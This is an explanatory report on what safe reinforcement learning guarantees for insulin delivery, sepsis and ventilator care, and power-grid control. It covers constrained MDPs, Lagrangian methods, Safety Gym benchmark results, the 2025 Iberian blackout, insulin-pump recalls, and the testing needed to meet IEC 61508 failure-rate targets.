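# Safe reinforcement learning for medical and power-grid control: what deployment demands beyond simulated benchmarks

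## Safe reinforcement learning and the control tasks in hospitals and power grids

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measured harm, such as collisions or overloaded power lines, below a limit. Researchers have tried most safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated robots, but they often name medicine and power grids as uses.

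Before a learned controller doses a patient's insulin or sets the voltages on a grid, engineers, doctors and regulators need to know what safe reinforcement learning guarantees mathematically, which is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. They also need to know how fast each task runs, who makes the decisions now, and how well the existing controllers work.

### How a controller learns from reward

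One control task is managing blood glucose in a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose. The person wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and every five minutes a controller chooses how much insulin the pump delivers. The state is the person's situation at that moment, described by the glucose level and its trend, the insulin that has not yet acted, and the food in the stomach. The action is the next dose. Five minutes later, the controller receives a new reading and a reward, such as one point if glucose is in the healthy range and zero otherwise. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here a day of 288 decisions.

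The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the controller observes into an action. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The total matters more than the next reward because insulin acts over several hours, so a dose that looks harmless at 10 p.m. can cause dangerously low blood sugar at 1 a.m.

This set-up causes two problems in a hospital. First, the reward reflects how the controller's dose turned out but not what the right dose was, so the controller has to try poor doses to learn that they are poor. This is why training normally starts in a simulator. Second, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that researchers often simplify the problem by assuming that the controller's observation reveals the full state, but a glucose sensor doesn't show that its wearer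 ate lunch and forgot to announce it.

### Reward, cost and limit

A designer could discourage low glucose by subtracting points for it, but would then have to guess how many. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe what goes wrong on either side: with a small penalty the controller may ignore the constraint, and with a large one it becomes too cautious to explore. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It keeps reward and cost as separate numbers and asks for the policy π that solves

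maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways an episode could go. Most papers also use a discount factor, a number slightly below one that makes later rewards and costs count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

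Diabetes care already has targets that can be used to set the limit d. Time in range is the share of time a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement*, an international consensus in 2019 recommended that most adults with diabetes spend more than 70% of the time in that range and less than 4% below it. If each reading below 70 mg/dL counts as one point, 4% of a day's 288 readings gives a d of about 11.5.

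This limit applies only to the average. If a patient has no low readings for nine days and 110 on the tenth, the average is 11 a day. The policy satisfies the constraint, although the patient spent more than nine hours of the tenth day with low glucose. The cost also counts a reading of 69 the same as a reading of 40, at which a person may lose consciousness. A designer can choose a cost that distinguishes between such readings, or can require the limit to hold at every step (an instantaneous constraint), though an instantaneous constraint makes the problem much harder to solve. Su and colleagues point out that most power-system constraints do have to hold at every instant, but that some studies relax them into limits on totals because more methods can handle those.

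### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian method combines the two quantities into one,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, never negative, is what Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the "price" of violating the constraint. With λ at 3, one low reading cancels the reward from three good ones. Training alternates between two steps. The program improves the policy at the current price, then changes the price by a small multiple of J_C(π) − d. If the policy averages 20 low readings a day against a limit of 11.5, the price goes up and the policy grows more cautious; if it averages 8, the price comes down. In theory the process settles where the policy earns as much as the limit allows. Altman's theory has an awkward corollary, which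 Kushwaha and colleagues also explain: the best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Patients may not welcome a pump that picks doses partly by chance.

In practice, the penalty weight tends to overshoot because it responds to violations accumulated over many updates, and the policy drifts back and forth across the limit during training. Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel addressed this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) with a rule from control engineering that also reacts to the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces another update rule with the same aim, tested only in simulation.

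Even when the penalty weight, or multiplier, has settled, the trained controller may not meet the safety limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on eight simulated robot tasks from the successor to the Safety Gym benchmark, ten times for each setting. They compared a fixed multiplier, chosen by a prior search, with two rules that update it automatically. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the three approaches ended with average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8, so none met the limit even on average. In other cases the average met the limit, but results varied so much between training runs that individual runs could still break it. This variation matters in deployment because a hospital would install a single trained controller. Spoor and colleagues ask whether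 practitioners should train against a stricter limit than the one they need. Engineers can also add a separate run-time safeguard that blocks or corrects actions it predicts to be unsafe.

### Tasks in medicine

A hospital or a control room can use a learned controller either in an advisory role, where a person approves each action, or in closed loop, where the controller acts by itself.

Insulin delivery already runs in closed loop, without reinforcement learning. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these devices, lists six clinically approved systems, which adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes. They are called "hybrid" closed loop because doctors choose the settings and the wearer still announces meals, but nobody approves the individual doses. A learned controller would also have to act without approval for each dose, since no one can review up to 288 doses a day. *Artificial intelligence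 in glycemic management for diabetes* describes algorithms that adjust injected doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Those decisions are less frequent, so an algorithm can more easily serve as an adviser, with a clinician reviewing each change.

Reinforcement learning for insulin pumps faces strong competition from conventional controllers. Most commercial systems use model predictive control, in which the software uses a mathematical model of how insulin and food affect glucose to forecast coming levels. It picks the dose that brings the forecast closest to the target, then repeats the process at the next reading. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts usually reach 30 to 60 minutes ahead. One widely used pump, the MiniMed 780G, relies instead on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which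 sets the dose from the current distance to the target, the accumulated past distance and the rate of change. PID control is simple and easy to inspect. According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, its main weakness is that it can respond only after glucose has moved, which is late after a large meal.

These controllers set the standard that a learned controller has to meet. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which automated delivery raised time in range by 10.66 percentage points, about two and a half hours a day, with no significant increase in severe low glucose. They also cite records from 8,542 older users of the MiniMed 780G, who averaged 78.4% of the time in range and 0.9% below 70 mg/dL. A learned controller that only just met the 4% consensus limit would leave those users with low glucose more often than they have now. According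 to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*, the American Diabetes Association now designates automated systems "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes.

Sepsis is a harder problem. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often collapses. Clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can starve tissue of blood. Doctors set the plan and nurses adjust the drip, within minutes if the patient is unstable, while decisions about fluids play out over hours. Researchers who train policies on hospital records commonly divide each stay into four-hour blocks, which are too long to capture the fastest of these adjustments. A learned policy's realistic first use is to advise clinicians.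 The baseline for judging it would be clinicians who follow dosing protocols, such as titrating the vasopressor to a mean arterial pressure of about 65 mmHg.

*Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes sepsis as a great candidate for reinforcement learning because it involves many simultaneous measurements that need constant attention. The review also shows why the reward is hard to define. Survival is the obvious choice, but tolerability and quality of life matter too, and a treatment that looks worse today may serve the patient better later. A glucose controller gets a meaningful score every five minutes, whereas a sepsis controller rewarded for survival may wait days or weeks for a single score that also reflects everything else that happened to the patient.

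Mechanical ventilators raise similar difficulties. Clinicians choose the oxygen concentration, the volume of each breath and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, and the machine delivers every breath automatically. They typically revisit the settings every few hours, or at once if the patient deteriorates, so a learned policy could advise on settings without controlling individual breaths. It would again have to be compared with a protocol, such as the rule of giving injured lungs small breaths of about 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a treatment policy for drug doses and ventilator settings with a cap on every dose and a bound on the probability of death. Software can enforce the cap by checking each dose before giving it, but a probability of death describes a population of patients, so no measurement at one bedside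 can confirm that the bound holds.

### Tasks on the grid

Power grid operators have to match generation to demand while keeping every line current and every voltage within limits. They also plan for failures under the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to keep operating within limits after losing any single component. An action that keeps the intact network within limits may still violate this rule.

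Voltage control is the grid task closest to insulin dosing. Voltages should stay between about 95% and 105% of their nominal value, and strong midday sun on rooftop solar panels can push a neighbourhood's voltage above that range. Automatic equipment now makes most of the adjustments. Transformers and capacitor banks switch over minutes or hours, while solar inverters adjust within seconds, using a fixed curve that sets their output according to the measured voltage. Engineers choose the curve but do not approve each adjustment, so a learned controller that replaced it would run in closed loop.

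Another grid task is switching lines and substations to redirect power. At a substation with two busbars (the conductors that join the equipment), operators can relieve an overloaded line by moving lines, generators or loads from one busbar to the other. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, describe this as cheaper than changing what power stations produce. Choosing an arrangement is hard because a substation with ten connections has 512 distinct options, and four such substations together have almost 69 billion. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that simulates a month of operation in five-minute steps, operators make these changes by hand, guided by past practice, and no tractable method finds the best arrangement on a large grid. A person can judge a suggestion in five minutes, so advisory use is plausible. This is also the grid task most open to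 reinforcement learning, because no strong automated method already exists for it.

There is already a very strong conventional method for setting generator output. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest set of outputs that satisfies the network equations and stays within every limit. Its security-constrained version adds the N-1 rule, so for a grid with 1,000 critical components the limits must hold in 1,001 versions of the network. In many electricity markets, software recomputes the dispatch about every five minutes while control-room staff supervise, and a learned policy would most naturally propose a dispatch to them. The advantage would be speed, because a trained neural network produces an answer in one pass, while the full calculation can be slow. But Su and colleagues list core dispatch among the uses that do not suit safe reinforcement learning. A learned policy may occasionally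 breach a constraint, and optimal power flow or model predictive control gives firmer assurance.

Emergency grid control is too fast for a system that only advises an operator. After a short circuit or the sudden loss of a power station, equipment must disconnect the fault or shed some demand before the disturbance spreads. Su and colleagues give the time available as tens of milliseconds in one passage and 100 to 300 milliseconds in another, both too short for human approval. Protection relays do much of this today, using fixed rules that engineers write and check in advance. A learned controller would have to act in closed loop from its first day, and Su and colleagues doubt that training could cover every fault it might meet. They also consider relay protection a poor fit for reinforcement learning.

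Evidence on whether learned controllers can match these rivals includes incident records, robot benchmarks and mathematical guarantees. More direct evidence comes from experiments on simulated grids and patients, estimates from hospital records, clinical studies and trials in working plants. Standards and regulators determine how much of this evidence a developer must produce before a controller is used.

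## What failures cost and how rare they must be

Major blackouts and insulin pump recalls illustrate the harm a bad control decision can do. The incidents described below came from faults in conventional equipment, ordinary software and human procedures, not from reinforcement learning, but they arose in the same kinds of tasks that researchers want to give to learned controllers.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

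At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated and presented its conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators.

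Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so losing that equipment lets the voltage rise. On the morning of the blackout, operators damped a series of oscillations in the grid. Their measures also left some lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range.

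At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation near Granada. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second later 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later, 24 seconds after the transformer tripped, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

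The panel found no single root cause, but most of the factors it identified involve voltage control. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Spanish rules did not specify how quickly conventional plants had to respond. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Staff manually switched the shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Automatic schemes then cut off customers, which helps when generation falls short but does not lower high voltage.

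A faster automatic controller might have connected the remaining reactors in time, so the blackout partly supports automating this task. It offers weaker support for using reinforcement learning to do so, because the panel's remedies use technology that the industry can already deploy, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

The blackout also shows how hard it is to define a cost for a controller. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, reports that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. A voltage cost based on that definition would have stayed at zero while the grid collapsed.

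About 55 million people live in the regions affected by the 2025 Iberian blackout. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Officials confirmed eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attribute four of them to causes such as generator fumes and fires in homes without power. They also compared all deaths that week with the number expected from records going back to 2010. In Spain they found 14 extra deaths on the day of the blackout, which could easily be chance, and 167 by the end of the second day after it, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. The increase was largest among women over 84. Over the full week the estimate fell to 72 and the interval included zero, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would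 have otherwise. They found no clear increase in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval that also included zero.

Estimates of the economic cost of Spain's 2025 blackout vary by a factor of four. CaixaBank estimated nearly €400 million from card payments and cash withdrawals (The Brussels Times, *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025). The Spanish government gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November 2026, the energy company Repsol sued Spanish power firms for €120 million over the blackout (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms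 for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 spread more slowly at first. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced it to Ohio, where alarm software in a utility's control room stopped working without alerting staff. For more than an hour, they did not realise their picture of the grid was out of date. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and the overload moved to other lines. About 50 million people lost power, and estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking this blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths. A learned controller relying on the same data would have had the same outdated picture of the grid.

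### Recalls of insulin pumps and sensors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed all of the following recalls as its most serious type. In one, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. Someone who entered ".2" for a fifth of a unit of insulin would see a request for 2 units, and the error could multiply a dose by 10 to 100. The company received two reports of injury and none of death, even though users had to confirm the dose on screen before the pump delivered it, so asking a person to approve each action does not reliably catch errors.

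Pumps that stopped delivering insulin led to many more reports. When the Tandem Mobi pump detects a blockage, it suspends insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Some pumps detected blockages that did not exist. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report on the regulator's announcement. The FDA has also published a notice about false detections of motor failure in the same model. In another case, a phone app repeatedly crashed and restarted, draining the batteries of connected pumps. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 injuries and 85,863 recalled devices, or about 2.6 reported injuries per 1,000 devices.

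The recall most like a failure of a learned controller was also the smallest. When a pump lost contact with its glucose sensor, it had to estimate how glucose had changed during the gap. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) reports that one software version misestimated this change if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, so the automatic dosing could give too much or too little insulin. The record covers 85 pumps and gives no injury count.

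Sensors can do harm even when the dosing software works. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings below the true glucose level, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat sugar they did not need. By January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. If a controller's safety penalty were calculated from such readings, training or monitoring would count low glucose that never happened and miss real high glucose.

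The notices show that small, ordinary defects in this equipment can injure hundreds of people before a manufacturer corrects them. The counts are not failure rates, because the notices omit how many hours people used the faulty devices, and the device may not have caused every reported injury.

### How this harm differs from a simulated collision

When a simulated robot hits an obstacle, the program counts a safety violation and continues or resets the scene. Trial and error depends on being able to start again, which is impossible after a patient dies of ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that follows a lack of insulin.

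Harm can also appear after the episode has ended. Most of the estimated extra deaths in Spain came on the two days after the blackout, when the grid was running again. An evaluation that stopped when power returned would have missed them. Insulin also acts with a delay, so an evaluation could miss harm from a dose given shortly before the simulated day ends.

In robot benchmarks, a collision usually affects only the robot and whatever it hits. The Iberian failure spread from one transformer to two countries in under half a minute, so the size of the first mistake was a poor guide to the eventual damage. The people harmed had not chosen the risk. Residents of Lisbon, for example, had no say in how power plants near Granada regulated their voltage. Pump wearers agree to use a device, but they cannot consent to its undiscovered defects.

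A controller that stops whenever it is unsure can cause harm. As the false blockage alarms show, suspending insulin in response to a blocked tube is safe for a short time but dangerous if it lasts. Similarly, a power plant that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, but in April 2025 enough plants did so to bring down the grid.

Excessive caution also costs money. Leal (2026), in *Los españoles han pagado 2.000 millones de euros desde el apagón*, reports an estimate by the consultancy NERA that measures to prevent another blackout had cost Spain an extra €1.94 billion in just under 17 months. At that rate, even with CEOE's high figure of €1.6 billion per blackout, the measures would pay for themselves only if they prevented a blackout about every 14 months. This comparison leaves out deaths and other harm that the economic estimates do not capture, which may justify spending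 more. But a controller that kept the grid equally secure with fewer precautions would be worth a great deal, so a safety assessment has to include the cost of precautions along with their benefits.

### Turning costs into target rates

Engineers need to express acceptable risk as a number that a design can meet. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for this purpose. For a function that operates continuously, each level sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures.

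| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | One controller at the upper limit | 10,000 controllers at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one failure in 11 years | 876 failures a year |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years | 88 a year |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years | 9 a year |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years | about 1 a year |

For safeguards that have to act less than about once a year, the standard instead limits the probability that they fail when needed. The limit ranges from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

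To choose a level, engineers decide how often they could tolerate the harmful event and then account for the protection that other equipment provides. Suppose a grid operator would accept one blackout caused by its controller in 1,000 years. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, at the strict end of level 2. If separate protection stopped nine out of ten of the controller's dangerous failures from causing a blackout, the controller could fail ten times as often, which would require only level 1.

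If only money mattered, a looser target might be justified. A €1.6 billion blackout once a century costs an average of €16 million a year, and one every 1,000 years costs an average of €1.6 million a year. A learned controller that saved €5 million a year would therefore lose money if it caused such a blackout once a century, but make money if it caused one every 1,000 years. Accounting for deaths makes the target stricter, though the standard leaves it to others to decide by how much.

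At a given failure rate per insulin pump, more users means more failures. If 10,000 wearers experience ten dangerous failures a year in total, each pump has the same hourly failure rate as a grid that fails once in 1,000 years. If one in ten of those pump failures killed someone, a rate that sounds negligible for a grid would cause one death a year.

The numerical targets for these levels in IEC 61508 are meant for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software faults are present from the start, and the same input in the same state normally produces the same mistake, so the standard prescribes software development methods for each level instead. A trained neural network policy still has a failure rate in practice, because the situations that expose its mistakes arise unpredictably.

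### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all episodes, and the episodes are independent of one another. The probability that n test episodes all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so a tester can look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

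p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The same reasoning applies to continuous operation, where T hours without a failure give a bound of 3/T per hour.

One hundred test episodes without a failure only bound the failure rate at 3% per episode. If an episode is one day of insulin dosing, a 3% rate would mean about 11 days with a failure each year.

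To show that a controller has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a tester needs 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation without one. A single grid would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and ten thousand patients together would take 125 days. If one dangerous failure occurred during the patient trial, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, and the trial would have to last almost 200 days.

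The figure of 125 days is optimistic. Because all the patients run the same software, a phone update or a clock change could trigger one defect in thousands of pumps on the same day, so the hours would not be independent. A four-month trial also misses most of the year's seasons, holidays and illnesses. The bound covers only the version the patients used, so a developer who retrains the policy needs further evidence before relying on it. Above all, the trial exposes people to the risk it is supposed to measure. A controller 100 times worse than the target would cause about 300 dangerous failures over the full 3 × 10⁷ hours, although the organisers would presumably stop the trial long before that.

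Some tests are hard to run on a grid. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the procedure for restoring supply after a blackout has never been fully tested, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

Testing in simulation can bound only the failure rate in the simulator, however many hours it covers. Thirty million hours is 1.25 million patient-days, which 1,000 processors would finish in about 21 minutes if each simulated one day per second. But the result would not cover the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and on the real system. For example, if the simulated sensor never reads too low, the tests won't show how the controller responds when a real sensor does.

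In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that direct testing would take far too long for systems such as flight controls, with targets of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour or lower. They also rejected two common shortcuts. One extrapolates from the falling number of failures as programmers fix bugs. The other runs several separately written programs and assumes that they fail independently, which nobody could verify at such low failure rates.

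In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini estimate how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. If a tester starts with no information about the failure rate (a uniform prior), then after T hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). Under this assumption, a grid controller that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of getting through the next year, and the tester can be 99% confident that it will run without failure for less than four more days.

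### Ways to reduce the testing

Developers usually have some evidence before testing begins, such as proofs about parts of the design or years of experience with a similar controller, and they can combine it with test results using Bayes' rule. Suppose they are 90% sure that a controller meets the target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and think that otherwise its rate is 10⁻⁴. They would need about 47,000 hours without a failure to become 99.9% sure. That is a little over five years on one grid, far less than 3,400. But the test is this short only because they assume a bad controller would be very bad. If the alternative rate is 10⁻⁶, the same confidence takes about 5.2 million hours, or nearly 600 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that prior evidence of this kind helps with moderate targets but cannot support the most extreme ones.

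Rare-event simulation saves time by concentrating on dangerous situations. If a grid condition occurs on one day in 10,000, and 300 simulations started in that condition all go well, the rule of three bounds the failure rate there at 1%. Multiplying by the condition's frequency bounds failures from that condition at 10⁻⁶ per day, which would take three million days of ordinary simulation to establish. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a more sophisticated version of this idea and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones. The method still needs a realistic simulator, a good estimate of how often each condition occurs and a complete list of dangerous conditions, which is the hardest to get. Before April 2025, Europe had no example of a blackout from cascading overvoltage to put on such a list.

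Adding an independent safeguard reduces the required testing the most. If a controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and a run-time safeguard misses one mistake in 1,000, the combination fails once in 10 million hours, which meets the 10⁻⁷ target. Each part is much easier to test than the combination. The controller needs 30,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, which takes about three and a half years on one grid or three hours with each of 10,000 patients. The safeguard needs 3,000 successful interventions, and it can be simple enough for engineers to check by other means.

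Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguard is no more likely to fail when the controller does. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written separately by different people. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An insulin controller and its safeguard may share a more obvious weakness, because both usually rely on the same glucose sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the controller withholds insulin and the safeguard does not intervene.

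A safeguard also needs a target false-alarm rate. One that checks a pump's dose every five minutes and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would interrupt treatment about every three and a half days. If each interruption lasted until the wearer noticed it, the safeguard could cause the same kind of harm as the false blockage alarms.

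## What robot-simulation benchmarks measure

In reinforcement learning papers, calling a method safe usually means that a simulated robot completed a standard set of tasks, called a benchmark, with an average cost below a fixed limit. The best-known benchmarks, Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, treat each task as a constrained Markov decision process and score a policy by its average reward and average cost. These scores make methods easy to compare but omit much of what a hospital or grid operator would need to know.

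### How Safety Gym works

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because earlier papers had used different tasks and scoring rules, which made their methods hard to compare.

The benchmark has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, so even going straight requires coordinating them. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls.

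Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked spot, which moves once the robot reaches it. In Button, it presses whichever button is lit. In Push, it pushes a box to a marked spot. The robot earns reward for getting closer to its target and a bonus for reaching it.

Obstacles make the tasks dangerous. They are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has a version with no obstacles, one with some, and one with many. The 18 versions with obstacles form the benchmark.

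An episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with the objects scattered at random. At each step, the policy reads the robot's sensors and sets its motors, and the simulator calculates the resulting movement, the reward and the cost. The cost is 1 if the robot did anything unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise. In the 2019 experiments, the average total cost per episode had to stay at or below 25, so a robot could act unsafely in 2.5% of steps on average. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo trained for ten times as long.

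Ray and colleagues ranked every trained policy that met the limit above every policy that broke it. Between two policies that met it, they preferred the one with more reward or a lower cost rate, as long as it was no worse on the other measure. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. To compare algorithms, they averaged the scores over many tasks and three training runs, called "seeds", per task.

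### The 2019 results

The first experiments compared Lagrangian methods, which penalise cost by an adjustable amount, with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others published in 2017. At each update, CPO searches for the policy change that most increases reward while keeping expected cost within the limit. It uses a simplified estimate of how small policy changes affect reward and cost.

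Ray and colleagues compared CPO and two Lagrangian methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. Over the 18 tasks, CPO earned 78% as much reward as PPO but exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much. The two Lagrangian methods cut that excess to about 2% and 3% of PPO's, but they earned only 33% and 24% as much reward. On the walking robot, one of them stayed close to the limit but earned no reward.

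The result contradicted the 2017 CPO paper. Ray and colleagues attributed it to errors in CPO's simplified estimates and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the earlier ones. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the team tuned each method by hand and many newer methods exist.

### Newer benchmarks

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after software it depended on stopped receiving updates. They kept the three robots and three tasks, and added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and tasks that involve speed limits, several robots at once or camera input. They ran 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. The usual cost limit is still 25, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed around expected total costs.

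Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors, where the simulation ran 25 to 180 times faster. They trained PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually ten times each, for 500 million steps per run. They then tested the final policies over 128 episodes, again with a limit of 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Met the limit (of 24 task versions) | Highest reward within the limit (of 24) |
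|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price on cost | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price with a PID rule | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost exceeds the limit | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy how much of its cost budget remains | 6 | 1 |
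| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

No method was best at both earning reward and staying within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in only one version but rarely earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward more often than any other method but broke the limit in seven versions.

These tasks have little in common with running a grid. Su and colleagues point out that Safety-Gymnasium was designed for games, robotics and self-driving cars and does not directly address power-system problems. Grid researchers can reuse its template but have to build their own environments.

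Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, replaced the robots with industrial planning problems, such as choosing which power stations to switch on over 24 hours and running batteries on a small grid. They tested eight safe methods on eight cases, and counted a case as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a method came within 35% of the best possible reward with a cost below 25. At least one method met this standard in five cases, including both grid cases. None did for blending raw materials or for two production-scheduling problems, where a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible.

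A conventional optimisation program that enforced every constraint had calculated the best possible reward. TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, stayed within the cost budget in five of the eight cases, the most of any safe method. The grid cases are very small. The power-station case places five generators at a single point, so no line can overload, and the battery case has three connection points.

### Two policies with the same score

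Suppose the limit is 25 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Policy A has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has none in 97.5% of episodes, but in the remaining 2.5% it is unsafe at every step. Their average costs are:

Policy A: 25

Policy B: 0.975 × 0 + 0.025 × 1,000 = 25

Both policies pass, and a table of results would show the same cost for each.

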